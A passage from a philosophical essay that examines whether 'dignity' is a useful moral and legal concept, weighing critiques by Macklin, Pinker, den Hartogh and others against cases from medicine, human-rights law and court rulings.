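Den Hartogh thinks the order of explanation has practical consequences. If rights exist to protect dignity, then respecting dignity is the more basic duty and should take priority whenever the two conflict. He fears that this reasoning makes it too easy to restrict people's rights. For example, international agreements and national laws on medical ethics condemn as violations of dignity both surrogate motherhood and choosing an embryo so that the child can donate marrow to a sick brother or sister. He ends his article by recommending that the Germans change their constitution, which he calls "unchangeable".

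But "more basic" doesn't imply "should win". Suppose that people have a right to free speech because citizens need to hear the truth. It doesn't follow that a minister may silence a speaker whenever he thinks doing so would serve the truth. He might be wrong about what is true, and a right that he could override at his own discretion would protect nobody. So someone can accept the "therefore" in the German constitution and still think that the mayor should have let Wackenheim work.

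Den Hartogh's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that "dignity" is one-sided even as a description of whatever gives people rights. It suggests that the right response is always respect, which suits our ability to reason and govern ourselves. But some of our rights also rest on hunger, pain and weakness, which we share with other animals and which call for compassion. Hope needed water because he was thirsty, just as the dogs were, and a guard who brought it purely out of respect for a rational being would have overlooked that.

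## Could the word be dropped without loss?

A guard could have brought Hope water simply because he was thirsty, without giving dignity a thought. Perhaps everyone else could manage without the word too. In 2003 the bioethicist Ruth Macklin published an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* called "Dignity is a useless concept", and other critics have attacked the word both before and since. They make four complaints:

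- "Dignity" is redundant, because people can say the same thing more clearly in other words.
- It has too many meanings.
- People use it to bring religious or political beliefs into an argument without defending them.
- People believe in human dignity because it flatters them.

Critics often confuse three objections to dignity: that the word has no single clear meaning, that it is redundant, and that the idea is flattering. These need different answers, because the word could have one clear meaning and still be redundant, and the idea could be indispensable and still be flattering.

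### Deleting the word

Macklin thinks that people who appeal to dignity in medicine are either restating a more precise idea, such as autonomy or confidentiality, or repeating a slogan. She says we could eliminate the word "without any loss of content" (quoted in the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and the Seriously Ill Patient*, 2008). Bagaric and Allan go further in *The vacuous concept of dignity* (2006), arguing that the concept is empty rather than just redundant.

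We can test Macklin's claim by taking a judgment that contains the word "dignity" and trying to say the same thing in terms of autonomy, welfare or rights. A synonym would not count. As *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* points out, we could always say "intrinsic value" instead of "dignity", but that would change only the label.

One of Macklin's examples is medical students practising procedures on people who have just died. Suppose doctors fail to revive a woman in an emergency room, and one of them tells a student to push a needle into the sac around her heart for practice. Many people would say this fails to respect her dignity. Macklin replies that a corpse has no autonomy to respect, and that the real concern is for the wishes of the living.

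Consent and harm explain much of what could be wrong with the student practising on the woman's body. If she had refused permission while she was alive, the student would be overriding her choice. If her husband found out, he would suffer, and other patients might stop trusting the hospital. So let us suppose that she had no family and never expressed a wish, that nobody outside the room will ever know, and that the practice will make the student's future patients safer. Some people will conclude that the student then does nothing wrong, and they may be right.

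But suppose the students also prop the woman up, put a cigarette in her mouth and take turns posing beside her. This still seems wrong, though it makes nobody worse off and goes against no choice she made. Macklin could say, as Kant did about cruelty to animals, that it might make the students callous towards living people, but the obvious objection is to what they are doing to *her*. We could also say that she had a right, while she lived, not to have her body mocked after her death, but we would believe in that right only because we already thought this would degrade her.

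So something is left over, though it may not carry much weight. Den Hartogh puts the needs of living patients ahead of respect for corpses, and those needs could justify the needle but not the cigarette.

### A patient who has nothing to complain about

Miles Bore wrote to the *British Medical Journal* in reply to Macklin. He describes patients who understand and agree to a procedure, have their records kept private, and benefit from the treatment without harm, but still feel a loss of dignity. A former cancer patient quotes him in a chapter for the President's Council on Bioethics and gives examples such as flimsy gowns, gossiping staff, and being wheeled past visitors who can't help staring.

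Macklin could answer that embarrassment is unpleasant, so concern for patients' welfare already covers it. But suppose a surgeon entertains his team by making fun of a woman's body while she is under anaesthetic. The operation goes well and she never finds out, so she is never embarrassed.

The patient's lack of consent doesn't by itself explain why the surgeon's jokes wrong her. She agreed to the operation and not to the jokes, but she didn't agree to let him think about his lunch either, and he needs no permission for that. We can appeal to autonomy to explain why the permission has to be hers, but not to explain which acts need permission. To explain why he would need her permission to make fun of her, we have to say that it degrades her.

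Autonomy also leaves out people who can't make choices. *Dignity as recognition respect* discusses Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup, three gravely ill British infants whose parents and doctors disagreed about keeping them alive. In an earlier reply to Macklin, Killmister defined dignity as the capacity to uphold one's own principles, which no infant has. *Dignity as recognition respect* extends dignity to infants, since there are better and worse ways to treat a dying baby even though he has no autonomy to respect. Concern for his welfare explains most of these differences, but perhaps not all of them if he can no longer feel anything.

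Macklin's full claim was that dignity means no more than "respect for persons or their autonomy", and respect for persons might cover both the jokes and the baby. But it is no easier to say what respect for persons requires than what dignity requires. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), a review of the debate that Macklin started, finds that people also use "autonomy" and "respect for persons" vaguely and as slogans. Macklin can replace dignity with autonomy, which is somewhat clearer but leaves these cases out, or with respect for persons, which can include them but lacks the clarity that was her reason for the change.

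She is still right about many uses of the word. A hospital policy that promises to "respect patients' dignity by seeking their consent" would lose nothing if it promised only to seek their consent. The cases that count against her view show only that we need the idea of degrading someone, which is the distinct content Etinson finds in dignity. We could express that idea without the word "dignity".

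### What would Article 1 lose?

Article 1 of the Universal Declaration begins, "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights." Rosen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks what we would lose if the article said only that human beings are born free and equal in rights.

The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights disagreed about whether it needed the word. McCrudden (2008), in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, recounts that the Canadian lawyer John Humphrey left dignity out of the first draft. The French jurist René Cassin put it in, and Humphrey thought it added nothing. When South Africa's representative questioned the word, Eleanor Roosevelt replied that it was meant to explain why human beings have rights at all.

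But the drafters left the word undefined, so it explains little by itself. We also don't need it to show that rights are not a favour from governments, because "born" already does that. The sentence does say less without it, since people who have no rights at all are also equal in rights. But the articles that follow list many rights, so no reader would be misled.

The loss is clearest in Tasioulas's example of a man who violates none of his Black neighbours' rights but can't bring himself to regard them as equals. His attitude is compatible with "equal in rights", but "equal in dignity and rights" rules it out. The next sentence of Article 1 says people should treat each other in a spirit of brotherhood, but he might manage that towards people he considers beneath him. "Equal in worth and rights" would rule out his attitude just as well, so the idea of equal worth matters more to Article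 1 than the word "dignity".

Even if a word can be replaced, that is a weak reason to give it up. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* observes that the same strategy works against rights, which Bentham and Karl Marx both wanted to do without. We could replace "Jones has a right to five dollars" with a longer sentence about what Smith must do and who can release him from it, but few people would find this an improvement.

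### Kings and colonoscopies

The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, published a volume of essays on dignity in 2008. *Respecting Human Dignity* (Bhavsar, 2012) lists some things to which the Council has attributed dignity: human uniqueness, which animal-human hybrids would threaten; human excellence, which performance-enhancing drugs would threaten; and the human life cycle, which research to slow ageing would threaten. It is hard to see what these have in common, or how any of them relates to Larry Hope.

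The volume provoked Steven Pinker to write "The Stupidity of Dignity" for the *New Republic*. He called dignity "a squishy, subjective notion", as Commonweal reports, and argued that it is relative, fungible and often harmful. To show that it is relative, he told the story of a French king who roasted to death when his attendant failed to turn up, because he thought it beneath his dignity to move his own throne back from the fire. UK Human Rights Blog's *The march of "dignity"* (2012) repeats the story. Pinker called dignity fungible because people readily trade it for other things, as when they have a colonoscopy. As examples of harm, he cited the identical uniforms of Maoist China and the burqas that the Taliban impose on women.

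*Pinker on Dignity* (2008) replies that ideas about every moral notion vary between times and places, and that what matters is which of them people can defend. It also accuses Pinker of equivocating, since the king was protecting his rank and the patient gives up some composure for half an hour, and neither example bears on human dignity. The patient keeps her dignity throughout, which is why she could complain if the doctor laughed at her. Public Discourse adds that soldiers and employees trade away some of their autonomy, and nobody concludes that autonomy is trivial.

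Bird's *Dignity as a Moral Concept* (2014) helps explain what goes wrong in Pinker's third example. To clarify dignity's roles in moral reasoning, Bird uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between positive morality, the rules a society actually accepts, and critical morality, the principles we use to judge those rules. When the Taliban say that an uncovered woman has lost her dignity, they are applying their positive morality. Someone who says that forcing her to cover herself violates her dignity is criticising that morality. Pinker's example shows how harmful the first kind of claim can be, but it gives no reason to stop making the second.

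These replies show that we should distinguish the senses of "dignity" before we consider dropping the word. English speakers seldom confuse the senses of "right", which can mean a direction, a correct answer or a legal claim, and nobody is tempted to infer a legal claim from a direction. The senses of "dignity" are closer together, and people do shift from one to another. If Pinker did so while complaining about the word's ambiguity, less careful writers probably will too. His complaint therefore still justifies asking anyone who relies on the word to say which sense they mean.

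### What the courts agree on

Even people who use "dignity" to mean human dignity may disagree about what it requires. McCrudden compared court judgments from many countries and found that they share a minimum core of three claims: every human being has intrinsic worth; other people should respect that worth, and some ways of treating a person are incompatible with it; and the state exists for the sake of individuals, not the other way round.

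The core excludes a lot, including racial hierarchies and any form of nationalism that treats citizens as mere parts of the nation. But beyond it, McCrudden found little agreement. German authorities, for example, closed a "laserdrome" where players pretended to kill each other with beams of light, because they thought the game violated human dignity. The company that ran the laserdrome argued that other European countries allowed the game. The European Court of Justice let the ban stand, holding that Germany didn't have to show that other countries shared its view of dignity.

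A more serious case came before the German Federal Constitutional Court in 1975, after parliament had relaxed abortion law. The judges had to weigh a woman's right to develop her personality freely against the state's duty to protect life. They said they must consider both in relation to human dignity, and then called human life the "vital basis" of that dignity. In McCrudden's account, this made it inevitable that they would strike down the law. But American judges appealed to the dignity of the woman in 1992 when they upheld a right to abortion.

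Here dropping the word would have made a difference, because the German judges would have had to explain why the life of a foetus matters more than a woman's control over her body. They might have had a good explanation, but appealing to dignity let them give the foetus's life more weight without offering one. McCrudden thinks judges use the word partly to signal that a consideration is especially weighty.

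He warns against making too much of such disagreements, since he drew many of his examples from hard cases, where judges might disagree about any value. That is fair, and a similar survey would probably find no less disagreement about "equality" and "liberty". *There is no such thing as a right to dignity* blames much of the confusion on loose usage. It suggests that judges stop treating dignity as a separate right and stop confusing it with autonomy, though they could still use it as a foundation for other rights. This would make judgments clearer, but the German judges would still have had to decide whether a foetus has dignity.

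### Where did the idea come from?

Pinker also suspected the Council of presenting Catholic doctrine as public reasoning. He pointed out that "dignity" appears more than a hundred times in the Catholic catechism, according to the magazine America. The historian Samuel Moyn supports a related suspicion in a chapter of McCrudden's *Understanding Human Dignity* (2013), where he traces the word's place in constitutions to a specifically Christian idea of democracy in the first half of the twentieth century, and in particular to the Irish constitution of 1937. He concludes that people who want a secular theory of rights should doubt whether dignity will serve them well in the long run.

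People can accept an idea without sharing the beliefs of those who first promoted it. Monks ran many of Europe's early hospitals, but a surgeon today doesn't need to share their faith to work in a hospital. Commonweal notes that Pinker himself accepts that people's motives don't determine whether their arguments are valid. By 1948 some believers thought the idea of dignity had already become too secular. McCrudden quotes a Dutch delegate who regretted that the Universal Declaration did not mention man's divine origin, and compared the omission to cutting a plant from its roots.

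The complaint is stronger when it concerns particular arguments rather than the word's history. Suppose an official says that research on embryos violates human dignity, and his unstated reason is that God gives every embryo a soul. An atheist who believes in human dignity may feel that she has to accept his conclusion, even though she could reject his reason if he stated it. The remedy is to ask him what gives an embryo dignity.

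Liberals do this as well as conservatives. *Undignified Arguments* (2016) remarks that after liberal philosophers had largely driven the word out of academic bioethics, other liberals revived it to argue for assisted dying. Banning the word would not be neutral. *America* objects that Macklin and Pinker want to limit the debate to what individuals desire and what benefits society. People should be able to say that a new technology is degrading though harmless and voluntary, even if they may be wrong.

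### Is human dignity too good to be true?

In 1840 the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer called dignity "the shibboleth of all the perplexed and empty-headed moralists". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Friedrich Nietzsche thought that people believe in a special human worth because it flatters their pride and lets them feel morally complacent.

Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician living in London, suggested in 1714 that politicians invented a form of flattery to make people easier to govern. They first praised human beings as far above the other animals. Then they argued, much as Cicero had in earnest, that it was beneath the dignity of such sublime creatures to chase appetites they shared with brutes.

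If people would believe they were specially important whether or not they were, their confidence is poor evidence that they are, though the belief may still be true. This is a strong objection to anyone who ranks human beings above animals because our superiority seems obvious. It is a weaker objection to the belief that all human beings have *equal* dignity, because that belief is unwelcome to people used to ranking above others. Hope's guards, for example, would have found it more flattering to think that he had no dignity.

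Bird adds a distinction he finds in Nietzsche between valuing something and ranking it above other things. Someone may rank reason above every other quality because he is vain about his own, but it doesn't follow that reason is worthless. Vanity might explain why we rank ourselves above other things without explaining why we think we matter at all.

Nietzsche's further point is harder to answer. In an essay of 1871 he called ideas like the dignity of man "the needy products of slavedom hiding itself from itself". He thought that people who do miserable work need to believe they are more than their work, and that this belief helps them put up with it. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, is a good counterexample, because believing in his own worth had clearly not reconciled him to his condition. In a speech of 1852 he declined to argue for the slaves' humanity and said that the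 times needed "scorching irony, not convincing argument".

But an employer can tell a badly paid cleaner that her work has dignity without raising her wages, and the compliment may make it harder for her to ask for a rise. France similarly invoked Manuel Wackenheim's dignity when it took away his job. The German judges avoided such empty praise by tying dignity to a legal claim to welfare benefits.
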